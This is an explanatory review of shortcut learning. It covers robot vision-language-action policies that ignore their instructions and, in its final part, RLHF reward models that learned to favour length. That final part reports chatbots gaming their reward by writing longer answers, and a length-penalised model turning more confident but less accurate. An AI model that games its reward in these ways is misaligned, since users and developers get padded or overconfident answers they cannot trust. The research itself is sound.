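The inequality holds because H(l|a,v) can't be negative. Once the scene is known, the instruction can therefore add no more information about the action than the remaining uncertainty about the instruction. If each scene appears with only one instruction, that uncertainty is zero and a policy loses nothing by ignoring language.

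For example, suppose that a scene goes with "pick up the ketchup" in 95% of demonstrations and "pick up the milk" in the other 5%. The uncertainty is

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits.

If 95% of the instructions ask for ketchup and the rest ask for one other object, a robot that always fetches the ketchup succeeds 95% of the time. Ignoring the instruction adds 0.29 bits to the loss, provided the actions make it obvious which object the demonstrator wanted. If the two instructions are equally common, ignoring them adds 1 bit and the robot succeeds only half the time.

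Once the arm has set off towards the ketchup, the images show which task is under way, so the instruction matters mainly at the start. Averaged over a demonstration of 200 frames, the 0.29-bit penalty is about 0.0015 bits per frame. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* that a related imbalance pushes training towards visual shortcuts, since a demonstration with *T* frames provides *T* pairs of image and action but only one instruction.

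When each scene has only one instruction, training doesn't favor a policy that follows it, just as training in CoinRun didn't favor agents that sought the coin. The bound doesn't prove, however, that a policy will ignore its instruction. Many VLAs also train with a different kind of loss, so the figures in bits are only a rough guide to the size of the incentive.

### Blind policies outside LIBERO

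Lian and colleagues found a similar pattern on RoboCasa, a simulated benchmark with 24 household tasks. A policy trained without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same design with instructions. But neither policy did well, so the small gap doesn't show how much a better policy could gain from language. Their improved method reached 52.6%, which suggests instructions can add more than 3 points.

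Lian and colleagues also trained policies on two large collections of real demonstrations, BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, and tested them in SimplerEnv, a simulator whose scenes look quite different from the demonstrations. The blind policy's training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the policy given instructions. They call these losses comparable, although 0.13 is about 60% higher. In the simulator, the blind policy almost never succeeded.

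That failure shows that a policy can fit its training data fairly well without language and then fail elsewhere. They treat the failure as key evidence that VLAs learn a visual shortcut, but their standard VLA succeeded 55.2% of the time in the same simulator, so it can't have been relying on the image in the way the blind policy did.

### Training policies to use the instruction

Training on more varied demonstrations helps a policy handle changes to the scene. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 demonstrations with changes such as altered cameras and lighting. Its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5% overall, and from 55.6% to 92.8% on the tasks with a moved camera. However, the score mostly measures whether the robot can still do the familiar task, so the gain is not evidence that it would fetch a different object on request.

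Lian and colleagues recommend recording more scenes in which several tasks are possible. This raises H(l|v), the uncertainty about the instruction given what the robot sees, so a policy that ignores the instruction does worse in training. Results on LIBERO-Goal suggest that this works for instructions the robot was trained on. It may not be enough for new instructions, since π0.5 scores 98% on the ordinary LIBERO-Goal tasks but 0% on the LIBERO-PRO versions in which the instruction names a different object.

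Their own method, LangForce, tries to get more out of existing demonstrations. It adds a term to training that rewards a high value of

log [π(a|v,l) / p(a|v)] = log p(l|a,v) − log p(l|v),

where π is the policy with the instruction and p(a|v) is the policy without it. The value is high when someone could guess the instruction much better from the scene and the action together than from the scene alone. To estimate it, the network processes each example in two ways. A set of 64 special tokens collects the information that the movement generator will use. In one arrangement they come before the instruction and can draw only on the image, while in the other they come after it and can draw on both. The robot uses only the second arrangement once training is over.

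LangForce raised success in SimplerEnv from 55.2% to 66.5%. With the special tokens but not the new training term, success was only 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training term. On a real robot, Lian and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. The standard VLA then succeeded in 71 of 120 trials and LangForce in 97. The researchers report only overall success, so some of the remaining failures may be dropped vegetables rather than misunderstood instructions.

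The bound still applies to LangForce. Averaged over the demonstrations, the ideal value of the added term is I(a;l|v), which is zero if every scene has only one instruction. LangForce can make better use of any ambiguity in the data, but it can't supply examples where the same scene requires different actions.

In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) change the order of training instead. The part of a VLA that generates movements usually starts from random weights. They argue that it quickly learns visual shortcuts and that its errors then damage the language abilities of the model it is attached to. They first train this part on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen, and add the instructions afterwards. The robot is meant to learn which movements are possible in a scene before it learns to use instructions to choose between them.

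They compared the result with other policies on LIBERO-PRO. Half of the test swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction, and the other half asks for a different object in the same scene. A policy that replays a movement from training fails both halves. The table averages each policy's results over the four suites.

| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object requested | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
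| OpenVLA and π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT, vision-language model protected from the movement generator's errors | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, whole network trained together | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce was much better than π0.5 at fetching a different object but worse at finding objects that had moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that forcing the policy to depend on language made it use the image less. APT did better on both tasks, though it still failed almost three quarters of the time.

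These policies also differ in their design and earlier training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training order. A separate comparison on simulated pick-and-place tasks isolates it better. Among policies with the same design and the whole network trained together, adding the stage without language raised success with unfamiliar objects from 56% to 84%.

On a real robot, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 pick-and-place trials with unfamiliar objects, while π0.5 succeeded in 36. Some of these trials also had unfamiliar containers or surroundings. With familiar objects, the two did almost equally well, with APT succeeding in 29 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 27.

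The difference was larger when a single instruction described two tasks, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing the box, then moving a pepper to a plate. Both policies succeeded at each task separately more than 80% of the time. Given the combined instruction, π0.5 almost always failed, often because it tried to put everything in the box. APT usually went on to the second task.

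## What the internals of robot policies reveal

When a robot is asked for milk and fetches the soup, its network may have lost the request, kept it without using it, or used it while something else had a stronger influence on the movement. The arm goes to the wrong place in all three cases, so watching it can't show which one occurred. Researchers have therefore begun to read, copy and block the signals inside the networks.

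Much of this work concerns π0.5, which has two parts. A vision-language model, PaliGemma, takes in the camera images and the instruction as tokens, small pieces such as a patch of an image or part of a word. A smaller network, the *action expert*, plans the arm's next movements by flow matching, which starts from random noise and adjusts it step by step into a usable plan. Both networks are stacks of layers, and in each layer *attention* sets how much each token draws from other tokens.

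### Replaying one task during another

Grant and colleagues used activation injection to find out what the final layers of π0.5's action expert represent. They recorded activations from the last two of the expert's 18 layers while π0.5 completed task A, then wrote them over the live activations while the model ran with task B's scene and instruction. If these layers held something like "fetch the bowl", the robot could still look for the bowl in the new scene, but if they held a particular movement, it would repeat that movement regardless of the scene.

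To score the result, they used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two movements have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If *a* is the movement under injection, and *a*_A and *a*_B are the normal movements for the two tasks, then

Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

is positive when the robot moves more as it does in task A. The *override rate* is the share of cases with Δ above 0.05, leaving out near-ties where Δ is between −0.05 and 0.05.

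| Model | Completed task B | Override rate without near-ties | Override rate with near-ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 2.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5.0% | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 0.0% | 99.8% | 39.5% |
| SmolVLA | 0.0% | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 57.0% | 6.7% (by gripper velocity) |

π0.5 repeated task A's movement in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. X-VLA's rate looks just as high, but 60% of its time steps were near-ties. GR00T's rate fell from 57.0% to 6.7% mainly because the second figure compares the gripper's velocity instead of the network's output. Injection clearly stopped GR00T from doing task B, but whether it made the robot do task A depends on the measure.

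SmolVLA's 52.1% averages 78.6% for injections into its action expert and 25.6% for injections into its vision-language model. Its design also let the researchers replace only part of what each layer passes on, so the intervention was weaker than in π0.5. The lower rates for SmolVLA and GR00T are therefore not good evidence that these policies have a more flexible grasp of the task.

The 99.6% for π0.5 also proves less than it seems to. The last layer feeds straight into the movement plan, and an appendix to the paper works out what happens when the recorded activations replace it completely:

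final plan = recorded plan for A + (new noise − recorded noise).

This formula includes nothing from task B's scene or instruction. Injection at this point is close to playing back the recorded movement, so one would expect a high override rate however the policy chose that movement. The rate was 54 out of 54 whether Grant and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 168, 512 or 1,693 demonstrations. Even when they injected the recorded activations in shuffled order, 70–87% of episodes counted as following task A, so the score doesn't require the robot to retrace the same path.

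Partial injection is more informative because the policy's own activations can still move the arm towards task B. With an equal mix of live and recorded activations, the robot followed task A in 34 of 35 runs. With a quarter recorded, it followed task A in only 4 runs, but it also completed task B less often, in 19 runs compared with 34 when nothing was injected.

Disruption alone doesn't explain these results. When the researchers injected a random vector of the same size, the movement was closer to A's than to B's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about chance level. This control matters because the action expert is easy to break. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, split activations into many features and edited them one at a time. Edits to π0.5's action expert made the robot fail under nearly every method of choosing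 the feature, while edits to the vision-language model had little effect. A failure after an edit to the action expert is therefore weak evidence about what the edited feature represented.

### A movement tied to fixed coordinates

Grant and colleagues conclude that the action expert stores movements tied to fixed coordinates. Each movement takes the gripper to a particular point in space, regardless of what is there.

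They tested this on a real arm, a UR10e, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. One task was to put a plush toy in a bowl and another was to stack a gray block on a blue one. When they injected the block task while asking for the toy task, the arm stacked the blocks in 26 of 26 runs. When they injected the toy task while asking for the block task, it moved the toy in 18 of 26 runs, and in the other 8 it reached for the toy first but failed to grip it. Without injection, the arm did not do the unrequested task in any of 49 runs.

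The researchers then moved the object 10–15 cm from its position in the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm went to the recorded position, closed its gripper and released. If another block was there, the arm picked it up. Otherwise, the gripper closed on air.

However, when the researchers gave the same policy the ordinary instruction and injected nothing, it reached for the object in its new place. The fixed coordinates therefore came from the recording, and without the injection the policy could use its cameras to find an object that had moved that far.

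Grant and colleagues suggest that the fixed coordinates explain why VLAs fail when objects move, but the injection results don't establish this. A policy that located the object visually would also have computed a particular movement by its last layers, and replaying that movement would take the arm to the same empty spot. They also note that they did not test shifting the whole simulated scene, which would show whether the movement depends on absolute position or on position relative to the surroundings. Determining how the policy computes its destination requires examining earlier layers.

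### The requested object is still readable

Jiang and colleagues examined the internals of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two of the policies that had mostly reached for a scene's usual object when asked for a different one. Using 60 combinations of ten scenes and six requested objects, they trained linear probes on the activations at the instruction's tokens. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, both before and after the models trained on the robot tasks.

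So the network had not erased the request. This isn't very surprising, since the probes read the same tokens that bring the object's name into the network. The name can stay in those tokens even if no later part of the network uses it.

To see whether a changed instruction reached the movement plan, they applied the network's final readout to each earlier layer, as if the network had stopped there. They then measured how far this early plan moved away from the plan for the original instruction:

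D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖²,

where *â* is the plan read at a given layer and *d* is the number of actions. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed the plan least. Naming another visible object changed it more, and an unrelated sentence changed it most.

The instruction therefore affects the plan, which rules out the simplest version of "kept but unused". But *D* measures how much the plan changes, not whether the arm is heading for the requested object. An unrelated sentence that requested nothing had the largest effect.

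Jiang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of token contributes to the action expert through attention. In π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, about 10% on a real robot and under 2% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. They describe these shares as weak, but a small share could be enough to choose between two objects. Also, if information about the instruction first passes into the image tokens, the measure counts it as part of the image's share.

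Their last analysis asked what training on robot tasks did to the instruction's activations. They split the activations into 12 components shared by the versions before and after training, then measured how much of each component's variation the scene explains beyond what the requested object explains:

U_scene = R²(scene and object) − R²(object alone).

Jiang and colleagues calculated the object's own contribution in the same way. From the second layer onwards, every component came to depend more on the scene and less on the object. This fits the robots' preference for the usual object, but it is a correlation, and they don't claim that it causes the failures.

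Adding this information where it is missing tests more directly whether the network uses it. Grant and colleagues did this on LIBERO-Goal, where several tasks share one scene. When they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words, π0.5 completed the chosen task in 12 of 150 episodes, down from 139. They then took the average difference between the activations for the real instruction and for the filler, and added it at an early layer of PaliGemma with the filler still in place. Successes rose to 113, compared with 6 for a random addition of the same size.

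Editing the activations along a single direction was therefore enough to set which task π0.5 did. Similar edits restored the chosen task in three other VLAs, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. The same kind of information can control the arm on LIBERO-Goal, where training required the policy to use it, but fails to redirect the arm on LIBERO-Object. Grant and colleagues did not test whether such an edit could override a competing instruction.

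### The scene shortcut and the instruction shortcut

Suppose that in every demonstration of fetching the milk, the milk stood at the back left of the table. The robot is then asked for milk in a scene from the soup demonstrations, where the milk is somewhere at the front. It might go to the soup, because this scene always went with soup, or to the back left, because the word "milk" always went with that spot. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the first the *scene shortcut* and the second the *instruction shortcut*.

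Moving the target without changing the request can't distinguish a policy that learned a destination for each scene from one that learned a destination for each requested object, since both go to the target's old place. Zhang and colleagues therefore also kept the scene fixed, requested a different object, and recorded where the gripper first closed. They tested six VLAs on five LIBERO-Object tasks. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's original target, so the instruction had little effect on where they went. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, as did π0.5 in most episodes.

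All six policies failed, but the three π models did respond to the new name, using it to recall a place rather than to find an object.

This conflicts with what Jiang and colleagues saw, since their π0.5 mostly went for the scene's original object. The disagreement could come partly from what the two teams counted. If the original object sits where the requested object used to be, the same grasp could count as going for the original object or for the requested object's old place. The teams may also have tested policies that behave differently. On the LIBERO-PRO tasks that request a different object, Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6% success for π0.5 over three suites, whereas Xu and colleagues reported 1% over four in their comparison. If π0.5 had failed every task in the fourth suite, Zhang and colleagues' average would still have been about 22%. Findings about "π0.5" may therefore not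 apply to every trained copy of it.

Grant and colleagues report that changing the object's name did not significantly change where π0.5's gripper ended up. This is weak evidence against an instruction shortcut on LIBERO-Object, because every task there ends at the basket, whichever object the robot fetches.

### Blocking each route from instruction to action

π0.5 also differed from the other policies when Zhang and colleagues moved the target and kept the request the same. The other five almost always closed their grippers at the old place, but π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes. This suggested that it could sometimes find the named object in the image.

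The attention from the object's name to the image supported the same conclusion. After the researchers moved a wine bottle, the share of attention that fell on it rose from 0% to 30% in π0.5. PaliGemma showed a similar shift before any robot training, but π0 and π0-FAST, which are built on PaliGemma, did not. The three policies already differed before they were trained on LIBERO, so that benchmark's narrow demonstrations did not cause the difference.

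The name's tokens attended to the right part of the image, but this doesn't show that the arm's movement depended on that attention. To test whether it did, Zhang and colleagues blocked each of two pathways by which the instruction can reach the action expert. In the *grounding pathway*, image tokens read the instruction and the action expert then reads the image tokens. In the *direct pathway*, the action expert reads the instruction directly. Blocking one pathway leaves the images, the words and the other pathway in place.

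This test used a stricter count, which excluded grasps where the moved object happened to be in another task's usual place. By this count, the unmodified policy made 29 correct reaches in 200 episodes. Blocking the grounding pathway reduced that number to 0. Blocking the direct pathway raised it to 64 and nearly halved the number of times the gripper closed at the old place.

The fall to 0 could partly reflect damage from blocking attention, because the network never trained that way. The rise to 64 is harder to explain by damage, which should not make the arm better at finding a moved object. In familiar scenes, π0.5 still reached the target in 199 of 200 episodes with the direct pathway blocked, so its basic skills were intact.

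The instruction therefore had two conflicting effects on the arm. Through the image, it steered the arm towards the object, but through the direct pathway it steered the arm towards the object's old place. The direct pathway usually had the stronger effect, so the arm usually failed to follow the instruction.

The familiar scenes also show why training permits this, since finding an object and remembering its usual place lead to the same movement there.

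### Strengthening one route and weakening the other

Removing the direct pathway still left 136 of the 200 episodes without a correct reach, so Zhang and colleagues also strengthened the grounding pathway. At each step of flow matching, the action expert predicts a velocity *v*, which says how to change the current plan. They calculated it three times: normally, with the main camera's image tokens unable to read the names of objects, and with the action expert unable to read the instruction. The differences estimate what each pathway contributes:

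v_grounding = v − v(image can't read names),

v_direct = v − v(action expert can't read the instruction).

They then replaced the velocity with

v_new = v + 5 v_grounding − v_direct.

The correction required no retraining and no information about where the objects were. On LIBERO-Object tasks with moved targets, it raised the robot's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%, and the share of attempts in which the robot reached for the right object from 22.0% to 52.6%. The unmodified policy never reached the moved milk in 50 episodes, while the corrected one reached it in 46. Success on the original LIBERO tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%.

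The gain may be slightly overstated, because the researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the starting positions they later used for evaluation. But it still supports the result of the blocking experiment. For the soup and the butter, strengthening the grounding pathway improved reaching even without weakening the direct pathway, which would be unlikely if the grounding pathway carried no useful information about the object's location.

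They compared this with an existing correction that strengthens the influence of the whole instruction. When the targets were moved, this correction left task success almost unchanged, at 16.4%, and lowered correct reaches for the soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. Most of the first grasps landed on the butter, which now stood in the soup's old place, so the correction had strengthened the shortcut.

The method helped less when the scene stayed the same and the request changed. Average success on these tasks across three LIBERO-PRO suites rose from 29.6% to 34.3%.

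### When the image overrules the instruction

In other experiments, policies followed a misleading image instead of the instruction. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained policies on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, then tested them with the angles swapped. In 99–100% of these tests, π0 and π0.5 did the task that had been paired with the camera angle in training, whatever the instruction.

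They traced how this happened by comparing the action expert's activations *h* with the average activations for two normal cases. One case, *c*_task, has the same instruction as the test, and the other, *c*_cue, has the same camera angle:

m = (‖h − c_task‖ − ‖h − c_cue‖) / ‖c_task − c_cue‖.

A positive value means the activations are closer to those for the camera angle than to those for the instruction. The value closely tracked how often the policies took the shortcut.

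The researchers then blocked attention one layer at a time in three models. In all three, visual information pulled the activations towards the camera angle in the early layers. In SmolVLA, language pulled them back in later layers. In the models that took the shortcut, this correction was weak or went the wrong way.

SmolVLA never followed the camera angle in these tests, which seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that it takes the scene shortcut. But it also did the requested task only 10% of the time when the angles were swapped, so it had not learned to follow instructions reliably. On a real robot, when the cup's colour and the background both pointed to the wrong task, SmolVLA followed them in 27.5% of tests. Whether it uses a shortcut seems to depend on the cue and on its training.

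Gerigk and colleagues also found that a policy can encode information from the image without using it. During training, they added a classifier that predicted the task from the visual features, and they trained the visual part of the network to make this prediction harder. π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and its success with swapped angles rose from 0% to 48%. Probes trained afterwards could still predict the task from the visual features, but this information no longer determined which task the robot did. The method was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs produced a policy that still took the shortcut about 90% of the time.

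They also penalised attention to the image, which pushed language's measured share of influence on the action expert above 90% in every model they tried, but π0 still took the shortcut in 68% of tests and π0.5 in 79%. A large measured share of influence doesn't guarantee control, which is a reason for caution about the attention shares that Jiang and colleagues calculated.

Some kinds of words in an instruction affect a policy's actions more than others. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded moments from LIBERO-Long and traced the effects through the action experts of π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Naming an object absent from the scene had little effect, in line with Jiang and colleagues' layerwise readout. Reversing a direction, such as changing "left" to "right", had a much larger effect. In GR00T,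 reversed directions had some of the largest effects on the action but changed the overall pattern of activations relatively little, so the size of an internal change is not a reliable guide to its effect on the action.

These results are less certain for π0.5. Wulff and Cangelosi relied mainly on attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping activations. When they checked the estimates by actually swapping activations in some layers, the two methods agreed closely for GR00T (correlation 0.95) but hardly at all for π0.5 (0.09). For reversed directions in π0.5, the two methods gave effects of opposite sign. Wulff and Cangelosi also scored every plan against the original demonstration and never ran the robot, so their results show that words influence the plan but not that the robot would obey them.

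### The same failure from different causes

OpenVLA-OFT can fairly be said to ignore language when choosing where to go on LIBERO-Object, since changing the request barely changes its destination. That description is too simple for π0.5 as Zhang and colleagues tested it. The instruction affected both how π0.5 processed the scene and which destination it chose, and the policy often failed because one effect overrode the other.

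Behavioural tests were enough to distinguish the scene shortcut from the instruction shortcut, but they could not show that π0 and π0.5 fail for different reasons when an object moves. Both usually reach for the object's old location. In π0, attention from the object's name doesn't follow the object, and blocking either pathway produced no correct reaches. In π0.5, blocking the direct pathway more than doubled correct reaches, so the policy already had at least part of the ability to find the object.

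The cause also varies between objects within π0.5. For the soup and the butter, attention from the name picks out the right object, and the correction helped. For the barbecue sauce, attention from the name barely favors the right bottle, and neither part of the correction helped. Jiang and colleagues illustrate misplaced attention with a case in which π0.5 attends to the tomato sauce when asked for barbecue sauce. That case may therefore reflect a difficulty with the barbecue sauce more than a general failure to connect names with objects.

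The target's distance from its usual place also matters. For targets more than 30 cm away, the correction raised the arm's success rate from 24% to 50%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the grounding pathway's contribution with a push in the true direction of the target, the rate was 81%. The policy could already move to most of these places, so much of the remaining failure came from a signal that was too weak or pointed the wrong way.

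## Language models that learned to write longer answers

A chatbot can learn a shortcut from its reward, much as a robot that imitates demonstrations can learn one from its training data. This happens because the reward often comes from another neural network that has learned a shortcut of its own. The best-documented example is length. Longer answers tended to score higher, so chatbots learned to write longer answers.

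### How RLHF works

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) starts with a language model trained to answer questions by imitating examples. Developers then collect preferences by showing people two answers to the same prompt and asking which is better.

Next, they train a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a number, r(x, y). Training fits these numbers to the recorded choices, usually by assuming that

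P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)].

For example, if one answer scores 1 point more than the other, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73% of the time.

Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO adjusts the language model to raise

average r(x, y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

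Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, so the second term penalizes drift. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

The designers assumed that the reward model would capture what people value in an answer, such as accuracy and usefulness, and that the policy would improve in those respects. Researchers noticed that answers got longer during RLHF, but according to *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal et al., 2023), they mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

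### Comparing answers of the same length

Singhal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preferences. WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from technical forums, where the preferred answer is the one with more upvotes. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies that a language model wrote, with instructions that made one reply in each pair more helpful.

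To find out how much of the reward gain came from length, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after RLHF within each band:

gain at equal length = Σ_b w_b (R_after,b − R_before,b),

where w_b is the share of all answers that fall in band *b*. Whatever gain is left over came from moving to longer bands.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
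| Average length before → after, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Total reward gain | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at equal length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with λ tripled | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, length accounts for all but 2% of the gain. That estimate is shaky because few answers after training were as short as those before it, which left little to compare. Tripling λ kept the lengths closer together, and length still accounted for 85% of the gain. On Stack, the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by writing more.

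This method also attributes to length the effects of anything that tends to come with it, such as extra detail. A large share for length therefore doesn't prove that the added text was padding.

### Rewarding length and nothing else

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that only counts tokens,

r(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|,

which is highest when the answer has the target length *L*. This works as a blind baseline for the reward model, since neither the question nor the content of the answer affects the score.

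A panel of simulated judges, built from OpenAI's language models, compared each policy's answers with the starting model's. The table gives average length and win rate.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| Length-only reward | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no drift penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
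| Longest of eight answers from the starting model | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned reward on all three datasets. The judges may favour long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT the length-only policy won more often than the longest of eight answers despite averaging fewer tokens (118 versus 141).

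It may seem odd that a reward that ignores the question can produce a policy that still answers it. The drift penalty explains this. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the policy that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/λ).

With a penalty for departing from the starting model, the reward only reweights answers that model might have given to the question. At λ = 0.04, the penalty weight Singhal and colleagues used, an advantage of 0.2 in reward makes an answer about 150 times as likely relative to the others. An off-topic answer that started out a billion times less likely than an on-topic one therefore stays very unlikely. Without the penalty, a length-only reward gives the policy no reason to stay on topic. Removing the penalty eliminated half of the policy's improvement on WebGPT and nearly all of it on RLCD,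 but almost none on Stack.

### Attempts to remove the length bias

Singhal and colleagues first tried to limit length while training the policy. They tripled λ, excluded long answers, subtracted a penalty for length, or rescaled the rewards. Runs that excluded long answers failed to train properly on two of the three datasets, as did runs that penalised length. In every run that worked, the answers were still longer than the starting model's, the reward was lower than under standard RLHF, and the policy won only 41–49% of comparisons with the standard one.

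The preferences used to train the reward models only slightly favoured longer answers. Always picking the longer answer would match 56% of the labels on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. The table shows this correlation and how often each reward model matched preferences left out of its training.

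| Reward model's training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, correlation 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced so that longer answers win no more often | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With added answers to the wrong question | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data removed the length bias on WebGPT, but the resulting reward model was barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the bias remained after balancing. Tracking individual examples through training suggested a reason, as the reward models' confidence stayed low on most pairs and rose mainly on those that fitted the rule that longer answers are better. Their confident errors usually came from following that rule.

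For the last row, the researchers added pairs in which a poor answer to the right question beats a good answer to a different question. A reward model can't learn these pairs without using the question. Adding them lowered the correlation with length on all three datasets without reducing accuracy.

Balancing worked much better on Stack. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote shorter answers than the starting model, at 148 tokens, and won 57% of comparisons with the standard RLHF policy. So RLHF can improve answers without lengthening them, at least when the preferences contain something besides length to learn.

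In every setting, RLHF made answers longer, rewards rose with length, and a length-only reward did about as well as a learned one. But the share of the reward gain due to length ranged from about half to nearly all, and no remedy worked in all of the settings. All three datasets were about helpfulness. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, its scores fell slightly with length (a correlation of about −0.3), and RLHF with that model didn't lengthen the answers.

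### Newer reward models and what replaced the bias

Evaluations now often correct for length. In the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, a language model compares two answers. The benchmark reports a *length-controlled* win rate, which estimates how often the model being tested would win if both answers were equally long.

Developers have also tried to remove the bias from reward models, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models a wrong answer to a maths problem and a correct one, which was either concise or padded to more than twice the length. An older model chose the correct answer no more often than chance when it was concise, but much more often when it was padded. Several newer models were more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded.

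On open-ended prompts, the correlation between length and reward among answers to the same prompt had an average absolute value of 0.10 across the five reward models. Singhal and colleagues had measured 0.55 to 0.72. The two teams used different prompts and answers, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the bias toward longer answers seems much weaker in current reward models.

Fein and colleagues also reduced the reward models' bias toward length by editing their activations. They took the average difference between the activations for padded and concise answers, then removed that direction from the activations before the model computed its score. In the older model, the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07. This is stronger evidence than a probe would give, because removing the direction changed the scores. Across the five models,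 average accuracy on the same benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Removing one shortcut may push a policy towards another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. But the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline in accuracy.

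The researchers interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. That is plausible, since Fein and colleagues found that reward models prefer wrong answers stated directly to wrong answers that express doubt. But the penalty alone could also have produced the confidence, because leaving out "I'm not entirely sure" is an easy way to save tokens.

The usual checks can miss length bias. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction that cut the average correlation between length and reward, pooled over all prompts, from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, all four of the newer reward models they tested tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction, and three had a stronger length bias than before. A policy learns from comparing answers to the same prompt, so the pooled correlation was the wrong measure. The team also surveyed 30 published remedies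 and found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating another.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* notes that people often prefer more detailed answers, which take more words. The ideal correlation between length and reward is therefore not necessarily zero.

### Whether reward models read the question

Length is only one feature that a reward model can judge without reading the question. It helps to think of a score as a sum,

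r(x, y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x, y).

The term *a* raises or lowers the score of every answer to a prompt equally, *b* rewards features of the answer regardless of the question, and *c* depends on how well the answer fits the question. A reward model with no *c* could still score the same answer differently for different prompts, but it would rank any two answers the same way for every prompt.

The term *a* has no effect on the best policy, because it cancels in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. But it matters to developers who use reward models to pick good training examples from many prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. This left every ranking within a prompt unchanged, but for all six reward models in their main test, the answers with the highest scores overall became less helpful, by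 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale of 0 to 4. So those models' scores contained useful information from the prompt, but in a form that doesn't help RLHF.

Ordinary training data does little to make a reward model learn *c*. As Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, each pair of answers usually appears with only one prompt, so a model can learn which answer won without reading the prompt. Robot training data has the same problem when each scene comes with only one instruction.

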